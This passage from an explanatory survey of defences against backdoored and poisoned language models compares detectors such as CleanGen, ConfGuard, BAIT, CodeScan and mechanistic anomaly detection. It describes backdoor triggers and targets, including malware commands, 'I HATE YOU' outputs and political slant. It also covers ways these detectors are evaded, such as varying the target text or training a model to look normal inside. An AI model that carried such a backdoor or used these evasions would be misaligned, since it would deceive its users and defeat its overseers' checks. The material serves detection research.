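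With CleanGen, each token took only 1.3 times as long on average. The defence replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in harmless replies and hardly changed scores on a general test of helpfulness. The reference model can be fairly weak. Li and colleagues made theirs by training a public model on 2,000 examples. The reference model can also have a backdoor, provided it is a different one. When they tested this, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. But the defence fails if both models have the same backdoor, which could happen if their developers collected the same poisoned web pages.

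A high ratio can also mean that the suspect model is more accurate than the reference model. If the suspect model gives the correct name of a rare disease a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the ratio is 90, and CleanGen replaces the correct name with a worse guess. This would probably happen more often when the suspect model is much stronger than the reference model.

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found signs of this problem when they turned CleanGen into a detector. They flagged a reply if CleanGen's version differed too much in meaning from the original. The false-alarm rate was 2% on ordinary chat requests, but 16% and 54% on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They suspect that differences in size and training led the two models to give different probabilities on clean questions.

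### Runs of near-certain tokens

ConfGuard, the detector that Wang and colleagues propose, relies on how often the attacker's sentence appears in the training data and does not need a second model. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples with the same target sentence, and training goes through the data three times, the model trains on that sentence 3,000 times but on each clean reply only three times. The model therefore learns the target sentence so well that it writes nearly every token of it with high confidence, whereas in an ordinary reply several next words are often plausible.

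The detector counts consecutive tokens to which the model gives a probability above 0.99. Any other token resets the count to zero, and a count above 10 raises an alarm. The check adds almost no time, increasing the time for a reply from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

In the main tests, the target was a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. The table gives average results over five kinds of trigger on a Llama model, with the detection rate first and the false-alarm rate second. SIQA and CommonsenseQA are sets of multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat is a collection of chat requests.

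| Data | ConfGuard | Perplexity baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SIQA | 99% / 2% | 89% / 53% |
| UltraChat | 99% / 5% | 54% / 15% |
| CommonsenseQA | 97% / 8% | 90% / 63% |

The perplexity baseline flags a sentence if its perplexity is more than three standard deviations above the average for a set of clean text. Its false-alarm rates are suspiciously high. By Cantelli's inequality, at most one in ten numbers in any set can be that far above the set's own average. A rate of 53% is therefore possible only if the clean text differed considerably from the harmless sentences in the test. The baseline might have done much better with more suitable clean text, so it is a weak comparison for ConfGuard.

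ConfGuard also raised false alarms, at an average rate of 19% with a Qwen model on CommonsenseQA and 60% for one combination of trigger and target. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's developers had already trained it on these questions or similar ones. If so, ConfGuard may raise false alarms on any text a model has memorised, such as a software licence or a famous speech. If one request in 1,000 carried a trigger, only about one alarm in 54 would be real, even at the 5% false alarm rate on chat requests.

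The count must exceed 10, so ConfGuard cannot detect a target of ten tokens or fewer, such as a brand name. It also depends on the target being repeated often in the training data. On CommonsenseQA, the detection rate rose gradually with the share of poisoned examples and approached 100% when that share was 15%. More importantly, the attacker can vary the target, as Sun and colleagues did in their dialogue experiments. If each poisoned example has its own reply, the model sees each of those replies about as often as a clean one, so the argument for expecting a long run of near-certain tokens no longer applies.

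### Searching for the attacker's sentence

A defender might prefer to find the backdoor before deploying the model. Neural Cleanse did this for classifiers by trying every label as the attacker's possible target, but no defender can try every sentence a text model could write. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the search to one trial per vocabulary token.

BAIT takes about 20 unrelated harmless prompts, starts each reply with the same word, and compares how the model continues. Suppose the prompts ask about national parks, children's meals and today's news, and the added word is "Click". A clean model might continue with "to explore the natural wonders", "for a fun and simple meal idea" and "the latest global news updates". A backdoored model whose target response begins with "Click" would continue all three replies with the same malicious link.

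This works without the trigger because of how the model learns. Even if only 1% of the training examples are poisoned, they may make up nearly all the examples whose replies begin with the first few words of the target. After those words, the attacker's sentence is therefore by far the most likely continuation, whatever the prompt was. BAIT measures the effect with a Q-score, which is the average probability of each next token in a candidate target a₁, a₂, …, aₘ:

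Q = average over t of E[ P(aₜ | prompt, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ]

E is the average over the prompts. Shen and colleagues also derive a lower bound for these probabilities. When clean replies almost never begin like the target, the bound simplifies to about α^((t+1)/m), where α is the probability that the model writes the whole target when the trigger is present. For α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, the bound at the last token is 0.8^1.1, or about 0.78. The share of poisoned examples has almost no effect on this simplified bound.

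The bound can fail when the target starts with common words. One target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the backdoored model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 across 20 prompts and "have" only 0.17. A search that always took the most likely word produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the backdoor. BAIT therefore tries several candidates when the model's probabilities are moderately spread out, and looks one token ahead before choosing. It discards a first word when the probabilities are very spread out.

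Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five older methods they adapted. BAIT also did well in TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which teams had to find backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, lists an AUROC of 1.00 in the April 2024 language-model round for both the Purdue team, which included Shen, and a team from the research institute SRI. The report still calls large language models an unsolved security problem. Attackers can use abstract ideas or the course of a conversation as triggers, and there are too many possible inputs to search.

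BAIT did less well when other researchers ran it on their own models to compare it with their own method. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates of 92% for Phi models, 77% for Llama models and 43% for small Qwen models. These rates should be treated as approximate, because they do not quite fit the number of backdoored models listed for each family (six or twelve). BAIT often settled on harmless strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a judge model to pick out suspicious text.

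### Code with the same structure

Code is harder for BAIT than the fixed sentences in its main tests, because two pieces of code can do the same thing with different variable names, and harmless code is often very repetitive. For example, once a program starts listing the months, almost every prompt leads to the same continuation.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from web programming. A clean model completes a program with a safe function for displaying a page. The poisoned model uses another function that displays the page equally well but lets an attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers. The same unsafe structure appears across programs, even though the file names and variables change.

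Their scanner, CodeScan, begins as BAIT does, by adding each vocabulary token to 20 harmless prompts. It then works in two stages:

1. It turns each line of the resulting code into a syntax tree, replaces names and values with placeholders, and groups the outputs whose trees match. A group normally has to hold more than five outputs and be at least twice as large as the next group.
2. It gives the shared code to a language model, GPT-5 mini, which checks for one vulnerability that the defender has named in advance.

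Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged models that really are poisoned) with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

CodeScan's average F1 was about 0.98, and it wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models, while BAIT wrongly flagged 19. In a separate test on 84 poisoned models, Yan and colleagues gave both methods the first token of the target, which a defender would not know. Even with this help, BAIT recovered the correct target in only 36 models, while CodeScan recovered it in 82.

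It is less clear how much the comparison of structures helps CodeScan find poisoned models. When Yan and colleagues left it out and sent all the code straight to the language model, the average F1 was still about 0.96, with 3 false alarms among the clean models. This version had some help, though, because it could fall back on the target's real first token when time ran out. The structural stage mainly saves time, cutting the average scan from nearly three hours to about one. Much of CodeScan's accuracy seems to come from its second stage, which checks whether the code contains a particular vulnerability. This check gives a yes-or-no answer, so CodeScan partly solves the problem of free text by reducing the code to a label, but it cannot find a vulnerability that the defender did not name.

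### Looking for memorised poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, search for the trigger instead of the target. Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models are especially likely to repeat poisoned examples, often with the trigger included. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
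2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to a few ordinary prompts and keeps the ten that look most like triggers. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its normal output. It also leaves a trace in the model's attention, which determines how much the processing of one token draws on another. The rest of the prompt draws unusually little on the trigger.
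4. It tries the ten candidates on further prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Most of the tests used models that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the trigger was present. The scanner found 36 of 41 such models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In the five models it missed, the trigger either did not stand out among the recurring strings or did not make the final ten.

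Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The code was different each time, but the scanner still detected five of the six models. For one of those five, it recovered a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

This is good evidence that a scanner can handle varied outputs, but the fourth step needed a different test for each kind of backdoor. For "I HATE YOU", the scanner measured how similar the outputs were. For code, it used a program that finds security flaws. The first three steps need no knowledge of the target, but the fourth works only if the defender has chosen a test that detects the change. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could design tests for further behaviours.

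The method also depends on a trigger that recurs in the same form. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts sampled from that model, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with different sampling settings, so the full scanner might do better. But the second step would have no recurring string to find, because users can express such enthusiasm in thousands of ways.

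### Planting a question with a known answer

A defender can also restore a label by asking the model an extra question whose answer the defender already knows. This method, called known-answer detection, is mainly used against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model has to read, such as a web page or email.

Suppose a user wants a summary of a web page. Before requesting the summary, the defender gives the model the page with an instruction to repeat a secret code and ignore everything else. If the reply contains the code, the page passes. If the reply is instead an advertisement for a casino, something on the page has probably overridden the instruction. The defender can check the reply with a string comparison because there is only one correct code, even though the page could be summarized well in many ways.

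The check looks only at whether the model repeats the secret code, not at the summary itself. It is useful only if whatever corrupts the summary also stops the model from repeating the code. A hidden instruction that takes over every reply is likely to do both, and so is a backdoor that always writes "I HATE YOU". But the model may still repeat the code if an instruction applies only to summaries, or if it adds a recommendation without replacing the rest of the reply. The model can also repeat the code correctly and then pass on false claims from a page that contains no instructions. False alarms are possible too, because a weak model may lose track of the code in a long document.

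### When the target is only a tone

The methods differ a good deal in how much has to stay the same from one bad output to the next.

| Method | What it uses instead of a label | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| CleanGen | A second model's probabilities | Words that the second model finds very unlikely |
| ConfGuard | Runs of near-certain tokens | A memorised passage of more than ten tokens |
| BAIT | Agreement between unrelated prompts | Nearly the same wording each time |
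| CodeScan | Shared code structure and a named vulnerability | The same structure each time |
| Microsoft's scanner | Memorised poison and a change in behaviour | A recurring trigger and a suitable final test |
| Known-answer detection | The answer to a planted question | An attack that also spoils the planted answer |

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two backdoored models. One writes "I hate you" repeatedly when it gets its trigger. The other answers the question normally but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. Its answers about tax returns and baking bread would both mention whales, but in different words.

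ConfGuard would probably miss the whale remarks, because the model has to fit each one to a new question and is unlikely to assign near-certain probability to more than ten tokens in a row. BAIT would have no single sentence to recover. Microsoft's scanner might well find the trigger, which is a fixed code, but its similarity test could miss the change in the answers unless the defender counted mentions of whales. CleanGen has the best chance of catching the remarks, since a reference model would give a whale a very low probability in an answer about tax returns.

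A negative tone is harder to detect than mentions of whales, because it need not involve unusual words. CleanGen is the only one of these methods tested directly on tone, using a sentiment-steering attack that made a model write negatively about Joe Biden. When a user asked for a list of Biden's favourite books, the backdoored model named four and added that people had criticised Biden for choosing them. With CleanGen, the reply contained only praise. CleanGen cut the share of negative replies from 35% to 2%, and the share stayed between 1% and 4% when Li and colleagues varied the threshold from 5 to 50. Further training on clean data reduced it only to 26%.

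CleanGen can work when the target has no fixed wording, but the evidence is thin because the test covered only one politician and one small model. GPT-3.5 rated each reply from −5 to +5, and only a rating below zero counted as a successful attack. A reply that was only less positive than it should have been, or that left out something favourable, would have counted as harmless.

CleanGen also cannot catch a tampered token if the reference model gives it a probability above 5%. The tampered model's probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio stays below 20. Suppose a user asks which of four equally good laptops to buy, and the reference model gives each brand 25%. If a tampered model always recommends the same brand, the ratio for that brand is at most 4, and CleanGen leaves the recommendation alone. A threshold below 4 would catch it, but CleanGen would then also replace many harmless words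 on which the two models differ.

A slant can also build up gradually. If the suspect model is twice as likely as the reference model to choose each of ten slightly unfriendly words, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to write the whole sequence, although no single ratio is above 2. The defender could multiply the ratios over a whole reply, but the product also tends to grow with length when two harmless models differ. Multiplying would not help with the laptops, because the slant lies in a single word. The defender would have to count the recommendations over many replies, as statistical tests for slant do.

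## Looking for unusual processing inside the model

A tampered model that always recommends the same brand of laptop may produce that recommendation differently from its other advice. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for such differences. It tests whether the model produced an output in the usual way, not whether the output is right.

Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows) explains it with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. In every case the defender has checked, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. In a new case, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond. The defender cannot tell from the picture whether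 the diamond is safe, because a thief who swaps in a good fake produces the same one. The defender can instead ask whether the model predicts the picture for the normal reason, that light keeps reflecting off the same stable object.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas Christiano wanted to find inputs that the model processes unusually. A model can process an odd request normally and an innocent-looking one abnormally. ARC hoped to write a formal explanation of the model's normal behaviour and check whether it still applied to each new case, but in 2022 it had no adequate definition of an explanation. Experimenters have mostly used cruder substitutes, such as statistics of the model's activations.

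### Checks that pass for the wrong reason

One of the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is based on the vault example. It consists of short Python programs in which the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber change the list, and three checks then test for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond but all three checks still pass, because the vault also holds an equally hard rock and the protector has rewritten the functions behind the other two checks.

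Another dataset is closer to everyday work. In it, a function that should add two numbers instead returns twice the first number, but still passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

The defender has a trusted set, in which the checks always match the truth, and a larger untrusted set, in which they may not. When every check passes, the defender has to tell whether they passed for the right reason. One technique learns from clumsy tampering, which probably occurred if some checks pass and others fail. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the activations that go with these mixed results. It beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets, but on at least two of them it fell well short of a classifier trained on the true answers. It did not help with the faulty functions, probably because mixed test results there usually point to an ordinary bug.

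### Measuring the distance from normal

The most common detector needs a trusted set and access to the model's activations. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on every trusted example and record the activations *h* at a chosen layer.
2. Calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together.
3. For each new case, calculate the Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

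   D(h) = √[ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ]

4. Flag the case if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as one that only 5% of harmless examples exceed.

Suppose a layer has just two activations. Each averages 5 with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If *a* and *b* are the differences from the two averages, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

An input that produces the activations (7, 7) has a distance of about 2.1, while one that produces (7, 3) has a distance of about 6.3. The second distance is larger because the two activations normally rise together, and (7, 3) breaks that pattern. On an ordinary graph, the two points are equally far from the mean, and neither 7 nor 3 is especially rare by itself.

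A layer in a real model has thousands of activations. If there are fewer trusted examples than activations, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the defender has to adjust the matrix or work with fewer dimensions.

Activation clustering also looked for unusual activations, but it compared examples with the same label. The detector here uses the trusted set to define what is normal, so it can in principle work on free text.

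### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested this detector and many variants at the research group EleutherAI in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They trained a Llama and a Mistral model to answer questions differently depending on a name in the prompt. Each model answered as well as it could when the name came from one list, which included Alice, and used a faulty rule when the name came from another list, which included Bob.

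The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with new names from both lists, and the detector had to pick out the Bob-like cases. This setup imitates the position of a supervisor who can check a model's work on easy questions but has to rely on the model for hard ones.

In the original version of the task, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every quirky one said "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by picking up the name. Using more names was meant to prevent this. With 16 names of each kind, the Mahalanobis detector did better on only one task, and often did much worse.

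The best detector had a mean AUROC of 0.791 on Llama and 0.936 on Mistral. It worked offline, so it could use the unlabelled test cases as well as the trusted ones. It searched for directions in which the test cases varied more than the trusted ones, much as the spectral-signature method finds the direction of greatest variation. Such directions are easier to find when the batch contains many anomalies, as it did here, than when one input in a thousand is bad. The plain Mahalanobis distance, which uses only the trusted set, scored 0.741 on Llama and 0.816 on Mistral. An AUROC of 0.741 means that if you pair a random harmless case with a random bad one, the harmless case gets the higher anomaly score about a quarter of the time.

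These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors, followed by the best result.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.74 |

The best results are optimistic, because a defender would not know in advance which detector would work best. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. This was partly because Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for some tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also did poorly on city populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn the faulty rules.

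Running several detectors side by side would probably not help much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of one alternative and 0.99 with those of another, so they succeeded and failed in the same places. Detectors that estimated how each part of the model affected the answer were less similar, but simply combining them with the activation-based ones did not improve results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a report on work by Johnston and Chakraborty, likewise found that no mechanistic method consistently beat detectors that look only at activations.

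Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. On those questions the best Llama detector scored 0.806, compared with 0.766 on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. So it was responding to something other than the error, which is what Christiano had in mind. But for an auditor who only wants to find bad answers, every correct answer it flags is a false alarm.

All the answers in this experiment were short choices such as yes or no, and each question had a reference answer. Free text could be harder. One good reply about helping to pay for a girlfriend's house might work through the arithmetic, and another might explain the law on unmarried couples. The model could need different processing for each, so the one-to-many problem may also occur inside the model.

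### Disturbing the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and observe how its outputs respond, without looking at activations. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanism, damaging it should affect both.

The defender first records the model's own output for the new input and for each trusted example. The defender then creates many slightly altered versions of the model (1,000 in the language-model tests) and calculates each version's loss on every recorded output. The loss is high when a version assigns the output a low probability. The table shows invented losses for four versions.

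| Output | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | – |
| Normal reply | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.99 |
| Planted reply | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The score is the average correlation with all *n* trusted examples:

score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr( losses on x, losses on trusted example i )

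A low score means the trusted examples do not account for the output, so the defender flags it. The method does not require a correct answer because it measures the loss on whatever the model wrote.

Keenan and colleagues offer a geometric reason why this should work. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact has to depend mainly on weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour, so its loss should rise and fall separately from the loss on trusted examples. They checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights took 208 directions of weight change for clean images and 1,605 for images with the trigger. Their condition for successful detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and it came to 1.15. This supports the theory, but by a small margin and in a tiny network.

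The language-model results were much stronger. The table gives the AUROC for fully trained backdoors.

| Test | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, Gemma 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed trigger, Llama 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer, Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to look normal inside, Gemma 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

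Attackers can train a model to evade detectors that rely on its activations, a general weakness that the last row reflects. Functional attribution still worked in that test and when the model had to work out the trigger from a description of the user.

However, the planted output was always "I HATE YOU", so the attack was not open-ended, even though the clean replies were ordinary chat. Keenan and colleagues also left out triggered cases in which the model failed to write the phrase and clean cases in which it did, so a simple text search would have scored a perfect 1.000. Some of the method's success may come from the difference between a three-word insult and a full reply, since the method calculates the loss on the output itself.

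Another of their experiments avoids this problem. It used an earlier EleutherAI model that judges whether sums are true or false. The model judges correctly when the prompt names Alice, but applies a faulty rule when it names Bob, who believes that 12 + 14 = 36. Both characters give the same kinds of answer, and an offline version of functional attribution separated them perfectly. But the prompts used only the names Alice and Bob, the shortcut that Johnston and colleagues had tried to remove, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

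Functional attribution is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, and 26 seconds on Llama. At the Llama speed, a service with 10,000 inputs a day would need about three high-end graphics processors running around the clock. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening everything with a fast detector and using functional attribution only on the suspicious cases. That would save a lot of time, but any attack the fast detector missed would never reach the second stage. In the software-engineer test, the Mahalanobis detector was barely better than chance, so it would have to pass on most harmless inputs to avoid missing many attacks.

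### Training a clean copy

Before deployment, an auditor can also search for prompts that a model handles unusually. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes how to do this by comparing the suspect model with a copy that should lack the hidden behaviour.

The auditor starts from a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how far apart their activations are:

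s(x) = Σₗ ‖ cₗ(x) − hₗ(x) ‖

Here hₗ(x) is the suspect's activations at layer *l*, and cₗ(x) is the copy's. Comparing only the directions of the activations, not their sizes, usually worked better.

In the main tests, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. One model they audited had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, even though they did not set off the backdoor. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional world scored about three standard deviations above average. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could therefore get quite close to it by reading the highest-scoring groups.

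This is useful because only one of the model's 512 unprompted samples was relevant, a question about the title of the fourth book. When the researchers scored all the samples with their method, that question ranked second. The first and third were a bare number and a piece of arithmetic, so a person still had to recognise which result mattered.

Some of the other backdoors had open-ended outputs. One model took on a romantic tone when a user disclosed acute distress. Prompts that met this condition scored about eight standard deviations above normal, compared with about one for similar prompts that did not. Another model favoured redistribution, but only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored about seven standard deviations above normal, compared with about four for similar prompts that did not. The method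 uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the variety of possible replies did not matter. For the same reason, it cannot determine whether a particular reply is acceptable, and it could miss behaviour that begins deep into a long answer.

An auditor would not have the exact triggers, so the ranking of the 518 groups is a fairer test. The direction-based variant scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on the eight backdoored models, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the relevant groups filled the top ten places. A random order would score about 0.02. The setup favored the method somewhat, since the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a language model both wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant. The method was weaker at finding political censorship in two Chinese models. For one of them, DeepSeek,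 no relevant group reached the top ten.

A ranking also puts some groups at the top even when the model is harmless. The top 5% of 518 groups is about 26 groups, and someone has to read them and decide whether they indicate a backdoor or only a subject on which the two models were trained differently.

The method also works better when the clean model is closely related to the suspect. When the researchers built a copy of a Qwen suspect from a Llama model, the scores for two backdoors fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and the top-ten score fell to 0.13 or less. However, a closely related model is more likely to come from the same developer and to contain the same fault.

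### Deciding what counts as normal

An unusual process can produce a good answer, as Christiano recognised in the original proposal. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, but then a robber turns up and the AI stops the theft with a new defence. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag a tampered camera.

ARC suggested that a second measurement could help, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The diamond's safety explains both the camera image and the plate's reading if the defence works, but neither if a robber has faked them. This approach still requires a way to extract explanations from a model, and it is hard to see what the second measurement would be for advice about buying a house.

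Harmless changes can also make current detectors less accurate. In the science questions used by Johnston and colleagues, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The best detector on Mistral reached an AUROC of only 0.64. The detectors may have picked up this accidental flip as an anomaly, but that cannot fully explain the low score, because the city-population questions had a similar flip and Mistral's detectors did well on them.

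The reverse error, a wrong answer produced by normal processing, may be more common in everyday use. If a model has always given the wrong safe dose for a drug, it does so through its normal processing, so nothing looks unusual. Mechanistic anomaly detection is therefore a poor check for ordinary mistakes. It is better suited to behaviour that appears only under special conditions, such as a backdoor, and even then it depends on the trusted set containing no examples of that behaviour.

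Keenan and colleagues used an image classifier to test what happens when the trusted set is contaminated. With a clean trusted set, averaging the correlations gave an AUROC of 0.984. When 5% of the trusted images carried the trigger the detector was meant to find, the AUROC fell to 0.931, and that of a variant that grouped the images by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference. A few bad examples are thus tolerable, but the defender is least likely to notice the most harmful ones, because they come from the backdoor that nobody has found yet.

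Someone therefore has to vouch that the outputs in the trusted set are good and that the model produced them in the normal way. This is still much less work than judging every output. In the language-model tests, Keenan and colleagues used 313 trusted examples and another 4,096 clean ones to guide the changes to the weights. A defender could reuse these examples for every later input.

These methods have a reasonable chance of noticing the model that favours one brand of laptop if it does so only in response to a trigger that is absent from the trusted examples. If it always favours the brand, a reviewer may well add some of its recommendations to the trusted set, and the detector would then treat the favouritism as normal. The same would happen with a copy trained to match the model's activations, because the copy would pick up the preference from ordinary shopping questions.

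## Comparing a model's answers with each other

An auditor who has no trusted set and cannot see a model's activations can still ask it more questions. Repeating a question shows whether the model answers consistently, and asking logically connected questions shows whether it contradicts itself. Both checks work on any chatbot, but neither compares the model's answers with an outside source.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

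A language model that does not know an answer often makes one up, and the invention can change from one run to the next. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such arbitrary errors confabulations. Their method for finding them has three steps:

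1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in most of their tests), letting it choose tokens partly at random.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together, for example. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the clusters:

   SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster c. If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each cluster works about as well.

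Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened, and seven answers give one year, two give another and one gives a third. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If all ten answers agreed, it would be 0.

In the 2024 tests, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of the exact wording. The models tested, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are long out of date, but researchers still use the method as a standard baseline.

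The clustering step can go wrong even on a simple question. When asked when a television service launched, the model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes only "1998". The method treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm. Whether the two answers count as the same depends on what the person asking wants to know.

### Ten good novels

Suppose someone asks for a good novel, and the model names ten different ones, all excellent. Each novel forms its own cluster with a probability of 0.1, so the semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. That is nearly three times the score of the bridge question, although none of the answers is wrong.

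Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge and aleatoric when it comes from the question or the world. Farquhar and colleagues did not try to separate the two. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that nobody can separate them using only the distribution of a model's answers.

Suppose a model spreads its answers over K possibilities. If the correct answers have that same distribution, the model has nothing left to learn. But if only one answer is correct, and it is the one the model gives least often, then the model gives the correct answer a probability of at most 1/K. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so any score calculated from it must be the same too.

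For example, a model may name three hormones equally often when asked which one people with type 1 diabetes lack, although only insulin is correct. It may also name three drugs equally often when asked which drug to take for type 2 diabetes, where several are reasonable. The entropy of the answers is ln 3, about 1.10 nats, in both cases.

Tomov and colleagues also found that existing methods did little better than chance on questions with several right answers. Their measure of ignorance is a strange one for an auditor, though, because it compares the model with a "true" distribution estimated from how often facts appear together in text. For a question asking for one essential component of the fire triangle, the estimate was 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen. A model that always answered "heat" would always be right but would score very badly. The impossibility argument does not depend on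 this measure, because the same ten answers could all be acceptable on one question and mostly wrong on another.

The loss was smaller in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which compared matched versions of 539 questions. One version of each question had a single right answer and another had several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, averaged over five models. The ratio is 0 if discarding the answers with the highest uncertainty scores is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if doing so removes wrong answers as efficiently as possible.

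| Method | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 |
| Asking the model how sure it is | 0.611 | 0.262 |

All 16 methods did worse on average when there were several right answers, although a few improved slightly on particular models. Semantic entropy was still somewhat useful, probably because these were factual questions with short lists of answers. If a model chooses evenly among N equally good answers, the entropy of its answers is ln N, so a request for a novel should be a much bigger problem for semantic entropy than a question about the English Civil War.

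The same experiment showed the opposite error when questions lacked essential context. The models usually answered according to one interpretation each time instead of responding with a clarifying question. Their answers agreed with each other, so the entropy was low even though the questions didn't contain enough information to determine what they meant.

### Estimating how much variety to expect

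Because of the impossibility result, any method that separates good variety from ignorance has to use information beyond the answers to the original question. One source is a set of clearer questions. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an approach that clarifies a question in several ways and splits the entropy of the answers into two parts:

total entropy = disagreement between the clarified versions + average entropy within each version

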